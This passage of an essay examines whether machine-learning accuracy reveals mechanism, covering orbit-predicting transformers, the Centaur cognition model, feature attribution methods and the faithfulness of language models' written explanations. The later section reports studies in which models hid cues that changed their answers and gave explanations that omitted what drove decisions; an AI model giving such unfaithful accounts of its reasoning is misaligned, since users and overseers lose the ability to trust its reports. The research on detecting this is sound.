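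A successful prediction favours one account over another only if the other was less likely to succeed. Kepler's rule and Newton's law both give the right year for Uranus, so that success is no reason to believe in a force. Observing a 258-day year around the heavier star would be a reason, because Newton's law predicts it and Kepler's rule does not.

Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss the protein model AlphaFold 2. It can accurately predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain takes this shape only when it is joined to other chains and bound to a haem group. AlphaFold has learned the shapes that result from folding without learning the physical process that produces them.

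### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits as Kepler did would also learn Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which made predicting a position similar to predicting the next word of a text. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

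On held-out solar systems, the network's R² was above 0.9999. Planets move little between records, so even a crude rule would score highly. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, a rule that repeats a planet's last position would explain about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average position. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's, so the network had learned a great deal about how planets move.

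The team then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new task) to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded moments, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 10,000 systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance. They ran this search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five left out distance, and none contained both masses.

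The task was feasible. When a very simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because all five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no short formula, a search for short formulas will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample. It is safer to conclude that the network's force predictions followed no simple law. Even so, a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly could not apply Newton's law when a new task required it.

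### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise from data in some ways rather than others. A network that has learned which facts determine a system's behaviour (the system's state) should generalise from new data according to those facts.

The probe is easiest to follow in the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move in a game and then took these steps:

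1. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tuned a network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it led to.
3. They recorded the labels that the network predicted for other sequences.
4. They repeated this with 100 different random labellings.
5. They checked how often the network gave two sequences the same label.

A transformer trained on Othello had a legal move as its top choice 99.9% of the time, but the labels it gave to sequences of moves did not reliably reflect the board. Sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, and those that lead to different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 respectively.

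The trained network was worse at telling apart boards that allow the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than boards that allow different moves (0.63). Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

The network could have had information about the board despite these scores. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, so a network that keeps choosing legal moves must retain more than the list of moves that are legal now. Training on Othello also raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. The probe shows that the network did not rely consistently on the board when it learned something new from a few examples.

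For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 made-up quantities, each a weighted sum of facts about the planets' state. The fine-tuned network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. The problem persisted when they trained a network on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses.

### Fewer bins, noise and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way Vafa's team set up the problem. A transformer represents each of the 7,000 bins by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot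 calculate the distances it needs to compute the force.

Using fewer, coarser bins helped. In a simplified problem with waves in one dimension, the shortfall from a perfect map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Dividing the number of bins by eight reduces the shortfall about sixteenfold, which would otherwise take about eleven times as much data. But very coarse bins make the predictions imprecise.

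The other solution was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors grew as the network used its own predictions to make further ones, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more tolerant of such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data Liu's team tried.

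Even then, the network did not learn to calculate forces. That depended on how many past positions it received.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² when reading the force from the network's internal activity | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² when reading the ellipse's size, shape and direction | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error of long forecasts | higher | lower |

Basic mechanics explains why a short memory has this effect. If a planet's last two positions are r₀ and r₁, and the time step h is short, its next position is approximately

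r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + h²a

where a is the acceleration, meaning the force divided by the planet's mass. The terms 2r₁ − r₀ continue the motion in a straight line. All that remains is to work out the acceleration, so a network that predicts well from two positions must calculate something equivalent to it. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

This reply shows that the original failure resulted partly from how Vafa's team represented positions and how much history they gave the network. The failure is therefore weak evidence that transformers in general cannot learn Newtonian mechanics. But the reply gives more reason to doubt the inference from accuracy to mechanism, because the network that fitted Kepler's ellipses predicted better than the one that calculated forces. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would have chosen the network that fitted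 ellipses.

The success with a short memory also depended on what the researchers already knew. They limited the network to two positions because Newton's equations need no more. They looked for force because they knew it mattered, and they acknowledge that their method of reading internal activity requires knowing what to look for. All the stars in their orbit data also pull equally strongly, whereas the masses in Vafa's simulations ranged from half to five times the sun's. Two positions show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is. The short-memory network therefore learned the force around one kind of star and could not predict the 258-day year around a heavier one.

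Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the mechanism to cope with cases radically unlike its training data. A collision that changes a planet's speed is a plausible example. Soon after the collision, a network that uses only the two latest positions would have enough information to predict the next one, while a network that fits an ellipse to the latest 100 would be mixing positions from the old and new orbits. Accurate predictions after such collisions would be better evidence that a model had found the mechanism than accurate predictions for any number of undisturbed orbits.

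### Centaur, a model of human choices

Researchers can check a network trained on orbits against known physics, but psychology has no agreed account of the mechanism behind human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, which was made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights. The training data were more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The paper presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Binz told BBC Science Focus, in *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, that one way to understand cognition is to build models that "artificially reproduce whatever is going on in the human mind".

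Centaur receives the instructions and a participant's earlier choices, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the choice the person made, so lower is better. The team tested it on people left out of the training data and then on unfamiliar experiments.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
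|---|---|---|---|
| The people only | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of slot machines (three instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none tested |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models, which scored 0.56. Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, and its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did.

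Some of these tests were easier than they look. Guessing evenly among three slot machines would score 1.10, so the specialised model's 0.98 was easy to beat. The training data also included experiments with more than three options. The logical reasoning items were based on a law school admission test whose questions usually have five options. Guessing evenly among five would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The logical reasoning results show that fine-tuning improved Llama, but they are little evidence that the fine-tuned model captured how people reason.

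### What Centaur uses to predict people

A simple rule can predict a person's choices well without describing how the person decides. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays more at first, then the right one does, and the person picks left 55 times and then right 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulated participant who started on the left and followed this rule would never switch, because the rule ignores wins and losses.

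Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed the task description, but it did worse than them on some tasks when the earlier choices were removed.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. One version removed the instructions, another removed everything except the sequence of choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical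 cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The test with the false instruction to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the records still showed them choosing other keys. A person who saw participants repeatedly ignore an instruction would also expect them to keep ignoring it. Centaur was also most accurate with the original text, so it made some use of the task. Liu and Ding call the problem overfitting, but patterns that also predict the choices of new people are at most shortcuts.

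In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur make whole sequences of choices by itself. In a task where the better slot machine changed halfway, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but adapted less to the change when it made the choices. In some runs it never switched. A simple learning formula generated the choices Centaur had to predict in this task, so this part of the study is only indirect evidence about people.

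In another of their tasks, people explored unfamiliar options more when they had six choices left than when they had one, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task and explored to a similar degree. Both findings can be true, because Centaur's average level of exploration can match people's even if it does not change with the number of choices left. But psychologists designed the task to measure that change. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people's behaviour better than Centaur did and also behaved more like them.

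Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur has the limits of a human mind. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) writes that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. Its training data included memory experiments with digits, so it could predict people's answers in them without having a memory like theirs. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that even if a model passed such tests, its successful predictions would not explain anything.

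Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no answer when it published. The article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the wider research programme survives but the burden of proof has shifted. His view seems fair. Centaur's accuracy is real and may be useful, but several of the results that would have distinguished a human-like mechanism from other ways of predicting people count against Centaur having one.

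An accurate model can still help researchers look for a mechanism. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a version of Akaike's criterion where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur, the paper's foundation model, scored 72.5. The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Combining the two strategies in a weighted average gave a readable formula that scored 71.7. The researchers had revised the formula to fit these choices, so it still needs a test on new participants.

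### Link uncertainty

Even if the formula predicts new participants' choices, people may not weigh the ratings in this way. Checking would require other evidence, such as a record of which ratings they look at before choosing. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. She argues that this, rather than the model's opacity, limits our understanding of the world from machine learning.

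As Buijsman and Durán explain, Sullivan's argument starts from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if more than 70% of their neighbours belong to another group. The town ends up segregated whatever the starting arrangement. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model with counters on a board or on a computer. The model can explain segregation in a real town only if people there actually move for this reason. Sullivan applies the same reasoning to a network that classifies moles from photographs. Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with disease, so she considers the network's link uncertainty low.

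Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that we know the rule in Schelling's model because he wrote it, whereas a neural network's opacity hides the rule itself as well as how a computer carries it out. Evidence that a mole's appearance matters in general does not show which parts of a photograph the network uses. It might rely on a ruler that doctors place next to suspicious moles. Räz and Beisbart accept that such networks can still give a weaker kind of understanding, for example by revealing correlations.

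Other philosophers defend a position close to Sullivan's, using the example of a network that models past global temperatures. The network reproduces the observed warming only when its inputs include human influences, and it agrees with established physics. Buijsman and Durán reply that this result shows that human activity matters for warming but not why. They also doubt that anyone could reduce the link uncertainty enough without the transparent physical model that already exists.

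The orbit experiments are a difficult case for Sullivan's view. Vafa's team generated every orbit from Newton's laws, so they had the evidence about how the planets moved. They still could not tell from the network's accuracy whether it used those laws. Sullivan could answer that the team lacked evidence connecting the network's calculations to gravity, which is also a kind of link uncertainty. But to get that evidence, the team had to learn something about those calculations, which meant making the network less opaque.

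## Whether a model's stated reasons can be relied on

Few users can study a model's calculations as Vafa's and Liu's teams studied their orbit networks. They usually have only the reasons that come with an output, such as a linear model's coefficients, scores that a separate program assigns to the inputs, or a language model's explanation of its own answer. People easily believe these reasons when the model has predicted well, although its accuracy may be no evidence for them.

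### Accuracy, faithfulness and truth

Suppose a model forecasts that a patient will do badly, and the stated reason is a low memory score. The forecast is accurate if the patient does badly. The reason is faithful if the memory score determined the forecast, and true if poor memory makes recovery less likely.

Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a classifier that recognises cows only by the grass around them can correctly label a photograph of a cow in a field.

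| Output and stated reason | Output accurate | Reason faithful | Reason true of cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, because of the grass | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cow, because of the horns and body | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cow, because of the blue sky | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a classifier identifies cows by the grass around them. Grass is a poor reason to call something a cow, but an explanation that cites it is useful because it warns the user that the classifier may miss cows on beaches. An explanation that cites the horns and body, as a zoologist would, is misleading because those features played no part in the output, and a user who believes it will wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a cow anywhere. People also give reasons that played no part in their decisions. Lipton mentions colleges that attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership", when the attribution often disguised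 racial or gender discrimination.

All three rows have the same output, which leads to a short argument:

1. A model's predictive validity depends only on its outputs and the actual outcomes.
2. Someone can replace the reasons attached to the outputs without changing either.
3. The predictive validity is therefore the same whether the reasons are faithful or unfaithful, true or false.
4. So predictive validity alone cannot show that the reasons are faithful or true.

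The reasons given by accurate models might still tend to be better. But any such tendency would be specific to particular models and kinds of explanation, and we would have to test the reasons themselves to find it.

Testing whether a stated reason is faithful means changing what the reason cites, then what it leaves out, and checking each time whether the output changes. Moving the cow to a beach would reveal the case in the second row of the table. Testing whether the reason is true requires evidence about the world from outside the model, such as an experiment.

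### Coefficients

The coefficients of a weighted sum are faithful by construction, but a coefficient alone does not explain a particular output. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.2 points for each year of age and by 3 points for smoking, and half of all patients smoke. Compared with the average patient, a smoker who is 30 years older than average gets 6 extra points from age and only 1.5 from smoking, while a smoker of average age gets the same 1.5 from smoking and none from age.

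Faithful coefficients are also a better guide to the score than to the outcome. Lipton notes that the American company FICO uses a simple statistical model for its credit scores, partly for interpretability. One input is the debt ratio. A borrower who owes $2,000 against a limit of $4,000 can halve the ratio by getting the limit raised to $8,000. The score then improves, as the coefficient implies, but the borrower is no better able to repay. A lender therefore cannot rely on the coefficient to learn what makes people repay.

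Size is also a problem, because nobody can follow a sum with thousands of terms. Lipton argues that a large enough linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The linear model's coefficients would still accurately describe how it makes predictions, but hardly anyone could use them.

### Feature scores computed afterwards

Most complex models have no coefficients a person could read, so analysts use a second program to score each input's influence on an output. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most widely used methods. LIME makes many small changes to a case, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to them. SHAP divides an output among the inputs by averaging what each one adds when they are revealed in different orders.

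Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) only for applicants who have a steady income and no debts. Half of all applicants have a steady income, half have no debts, and the two are unrelated, so the average output is 0.25. For an approved applicant, learning about the income first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5. Learning about it after the debts raises the output from 0.5 to 1. The average of these two increases is 0.375, which is the SHAP score for income. Having no debts gets the same score, and the two scores add up to the difference between 0.25 and 1.

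One way to explain a complex model is to find a readable rule that gives the same outputs, but the rule may not reflect how the model produces them. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which two inputs always rise and fall together. An explanation that uses only the first input matches the model on every case in the data, even though the model uses only the second.

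Scores for pictures are usually shown as a map that highlights influential areas, and such maps can look convincing for the wrong model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports that, for photographs of clothing, the map from a model trained on a general collection of photographs looked similar in some settings to the map from a model trained on clothing. In those settings, the map gives a viewer little information about the model. Participants in the study judged the models by their predicted labels, not by the maps.

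Many researchers treat feature scores as findings about the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, mostly in business research, and found this in about 42.5% of them. In some, for example, researchers concluded that customers prefer the features with high scores. The scores describe how inputs relate to the model's predictions, so claims about actual customers need separate evidence.

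### Equally accurate models, conflicting reasons

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and two tests, A and B, are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The tests agree on 68% of patients. On the other 32%, each is right half the time, so no rule that combines them can do better than 80%. A model that uses only A or only B is therefore as accurate as any model that uses both.

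Analysts often measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among patients and recording how much accuracy falls. Shuffling the results of test A lowers the first model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, while shuffling those of test B leaves it unchanged. The second model shows the reverse. A therefore ranks above B for the first model and below it for the second. Each ranking accurately describes its model, but neither is a reliable guide to the tests themselves, which are equally informative.

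Models that fit the same data equally well can give different explanations of it. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He suggested combining many good models into one, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that the same problem may recur, because many different combinations may fit the data equally well. Conflicts can extend to the direction of an effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave opposite signs to the score for the same feature.

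The two disease models at least disagree about some patients. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for models that never disagree. They trained several neural networks to copy the same expert's actions, then used a program to work out every situation each network could reach while pursuing its goal. Some networks took the same action in all those situations, but their rankings of the most important features differed.

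It is less clear that those networks reasoned differently in any way that matters. The ranking measured how the output would respond to a tiny change in an input, but the inputs were whole numbers, so such a change may produce an input that never occurs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) sensibly proposes that explanations should differ when equally good models reach their predictions in different ways. If the models differ only on inputs that do not occur, their explanations for real inputs should be the same.

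One response to the Rashomon effect is to report a range of importance values for each feature. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that calculate a feature's importance in every model that performs about equally well. In the clinic example, the importance of test A would range from 0 to 30 points, which shows that the data do not determine how much a good model relies on the test.

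Wang and colleagues tested whether agreement among models can help when explanations are used to learn about the world. They fitted models to simulated data with known relationships and checked whether SHAP and LIME scores gave each feature the right direction and rank. The scores were often reasonable on average but sometimes badly wrong, even for accurate models. Among the characteristics of the data, correlation between features contributed most to the errors. Scores were more likely to be right, especially about rank, when equally accurate models agreed on them, while agreement in the models' predictions was less informative.

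Agreement between models is a useful check, but models that have all learned the same shortcut will also agree. Wang and colleagues conclude that feature scores should suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. They also call high accuracy "necessary but insufficient" for reliable scores. "Necessary" seems too strong outside their simulations, because even the true relationship predicts poorly when the outcome is very noisy.

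### Written explanations

A language model can explain its answer in prose, which is easier to read than a list of scores. Some early systems used one model to choose actions and a second to write the explanations. Lipton describes a system in which the second model learned to imitate explanations that people had given, and notes that its explanations might not describe the first model's decisions, even if they sounded plausible.

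Today the same language model usually produces both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation can still be plausible without being faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that training for coherent and helpful text makes explanations convincing whether or not they are faithful. They cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

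The best-known evidence of unfaithful written reasoning comes from experiments that plant cues in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and justified the choice in writing without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, this time with hints added to the questions. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

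These experiments are convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer, but they only work when the cue does change it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such cues affect newer models less and less, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model whose answers are unaffected by a cue may still give unfaithful reasons for its ordinary answers. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

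### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that needs no planted cue. If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call an observer's ability to do this simulatability. The test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question, for example about a patient who differs only in age.
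3. Several language models, acting as observers, predict the first model's answer to the similar question. They do this once knowing only its original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer that the first model actually gives.

The normalised gain measures how much of the possible improvement the explanations deliver:

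normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. A negative gain means the observers would have done better without the explanations.

The team tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers. The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and self-driving cars. For the first six topics, the two questions in each pair in the main experiment described real entries in the dataset and differed in at most two facts. Earlier methods had changed one fact at a time, which could produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause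 after 40.

All 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%, but their rankings by gain and by accuracy were quite different. The table compares each model's gain with how often its answers were correct on the six datasets that have correct answers.

| Model | Answers correct | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 28.4% |
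| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49% | 11.0% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only slightly more than half the time, had the most helpful explanations. Explanations also helped more when the models reported high confidence, raising the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points compared with 4.5 points at low confidence, even though fewer of the high-confidence answers were correct (57% compared with 68%). The models rarely reported low confidence, so the comparison covers few cases, but it does not support the idea that accurate answers come with more faithful reasons.

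An explanation might help an observer without containing any information specific to the model that wrote it. To check this, the team replaced each explanation with one from a different developer's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, even when the outside model was stronger.

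In one pair of questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had been in the job for less than three years, while Sonnet's was low pay in a junior post for someone of her age and education. The second question described an employee with a higher degree who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet again predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

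Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is real but accounts for little of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations achieved a gain of 35.9%, and explanations from another developer's model achieved 31.7%, about seven eighths as much. For the other families, the share was over 90%. Different models probably weigh the facts in similar ways, so one can write a useful explanation for another. The remaining advantage might not come from observing the calculation behind an answer. If a model generally treats short tenure as a warning sign, that tendency may shape both its answer and its explanation.

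### When the explanation misleads

Despite the average gain, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five observers with the wrong prediction. These figures include cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway, so they may overstate how often the explanation caused the error.

One such case involved a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving". The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women in the car, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same two choices. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women but not a rule against swerving, although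 a single pair of questions cannot establish what rule the models followed.

Explanations can also mislead by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned over $50,000 a year in 1994. Its explanation gave her occupation as the deciding factor and discussed women's lower pay, but did not mention race or marital status. The prediction changed when the person was Black and divorced, with everything else the same. Because race and marital status changed together, this comparison does not show which of them affected the prediction.

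The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used facts central to the task. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. These results do not support the conclusion that the models were systematically hiding prejudice. In the breast cancer questions, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the pair differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy.

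The average gain varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to only 6.0% for the self-driving cars, where every Gemma 3 model had a negative gain. Gemma 3 4B's high overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether to believe its reasons in a moral dilemma.

### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that tests of this kind assume a stability that language models lack. A model asked the same question twice can give a different answer, or the same answer with a different explanation. A small change of wording or punctuation can also alter the answer, and asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision. So when a model's answer to a similar question contradicts its explanation, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the answer may simply have varied.

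Mayne's team measured part of this problem by asking two models the same questions many times. They then calculated the best score that any explanation could help an observer reach, which is the score of an observer who always knows each model's most common answer.

| Model | Measured gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Random variation in the answers explains some of the failures but not most of them. For Qwen, the measured gain falls 64.4 points short of 100%, and random variation accounts for 22.2 of those points, or about a third. For Gemma, it accounts for about a seventh of the shortfall. The team also tried three introductions to the questions for Qwen, such as addressing it as a physician or a heart specialist, and the gain stayed between 26% and 30%. This partly addresses the worry about wording, but the team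 did not try the trivial changes in punctuation that Herrewijnen and colleagues mention.

The objection remains strong for any single explanation. The ideal observer accounts for variation in a model's answers, but not for a model that gives the same answer ten times with five different reasons. Some answers may also have no settled reason. In one dilemma where either choice led to the same number of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen arbitrarily. That explanation could be faithful, but only repeated runs could show whether it was, and the main test uses one answer to each question.

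Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating written explanations as arguments for a person to assess. This works well when the person wants help with their own decision. A doctor who reads that a scan shows a fracture can check the scan, and the fracture is a good reason for treatment whether or not it influenced the model. But the doctor cannot infer from this that the model will notice the next fracture, because predicting what a model will do requires reasons that are faithful to how it works, not just true.

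### Whether reasons stay faithful after a shift

An explanation that passes a test on familiar cases may fail on others. In Lakkaraju's example, two inputs always moved together. The explanation was based on the first and the model used the second, yet the explanation matched every output. If the two inputs become independent, and each is above its threshold half the time, the explanation will match the model on only half of the new cases. The model's predictions will still be accurate if the second input is the one that determines the outcome.

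Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations of a neural network using real data on people from one place, then measured how often the explanations gave the same output as the network for people from another. For defendants on bail in two American states, agreement fell from 79% to 64% for LIME and from 76% to 66% for SHAP. For patients in two Californian counties, it fell from 81% to 69% for LIME and from 83% to 68% for SHAP. The team's own method builds explanations to withstand a range of small shifts in the data. With its best version, agreement fell only from 82% to 77% on the bail data and from 84% to 78% on the patient data.

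Those results concern old explanations reused in a new setting. An analyst could instead compute new feature scores there, but the evidence on whether those scores are reliable is mixed. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained a language model to judge whether reviews were favourable and used five methods to identify the words that mattered most. One of their measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness, is how much the model's confidence falls when those words are hidden.

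The researchers were surprised that the scores were often higher on unfamiliar reviews, but the scores for randomly chosen words were often higher too. The table shows the scores for a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, using DeepLift, one of the five methods.

| Reviews | DeepLift's words | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
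| Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Hiding words, whichever they were, disturbed the model's confidence more on unfamiliar reviews, and DeepLift's advantage over chance was unchanged. The most successful of the five methods combined the network's attention to each word with how strongly that attention affected the output. Its advantage over random words grew in six of the twelve moves to unfamiliar reviews, shrank in five and stayed the same in one. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) used the same pairs of datasets and found that faithfulness scores were mostly higher on familiar reviews, with Yelp as the exception. Neither result supports a general rule about whether new feature scores become less faithful after a shift.

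Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested models that first select some of the words and then predict from those alone. On unfamiliar reviews, these models were about as accurate as models that read the whole text. With this design, a user can be sure after any shift in the data that the prediction used only the selected words, but still doesn't know why the model selected them.

Some explanations describe a model's internal activity as a combination of features from a learned dictionary. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that a shift in the data changes which directions of activity the model uses, so a dictionary learned on familiar text no longer fits. In a small simulated network, the mismatch grew steadily with the size of the shift. They also adapted the dictionaries of real language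 models to unfamiliar text. For GPT-2, an early model, this raised a comprehensiveness score from 0.74 to 0.96 on prompts designed to provoke false statements. In one example, where the model was predicting the word "American", three features together appeared to push the output away from nationalities under the old dictionary but towards them under the adapted one.

These scores compare two dictionaries on unfamiliar text, so they show that the old one could be improved but do not measure how much the shift had reduced faithfulness. The geometric mismatch is also an unreliable indicator of faithfulness. When Lim and colleagues removed the mismatch completely by rotating the dictionary, but skipped the second step of their method, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

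There is less evidence about written explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as they let the two questions differ in one, three and then five facts. A correct reason for one decision may be irrelevant to a very different case, so this fall does not necessarily mean the explanations were unfaithful. Both questions also came from the same dataset, so the experiment did not test explanations in a new population.

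A clinic that adopts a model can run such a test itself, much sooner than it can check the model's accuracy. Faithfulness is a relation between the model's reasons and its outputs, so the staff don't have to wait three months to learn which patients recovered. They can take pairs of similar patients from their own records, use the model's explanation for one patient to predict its output for the other, and see how often they are right.

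## Whether transfer is necessary or sufficient for trust

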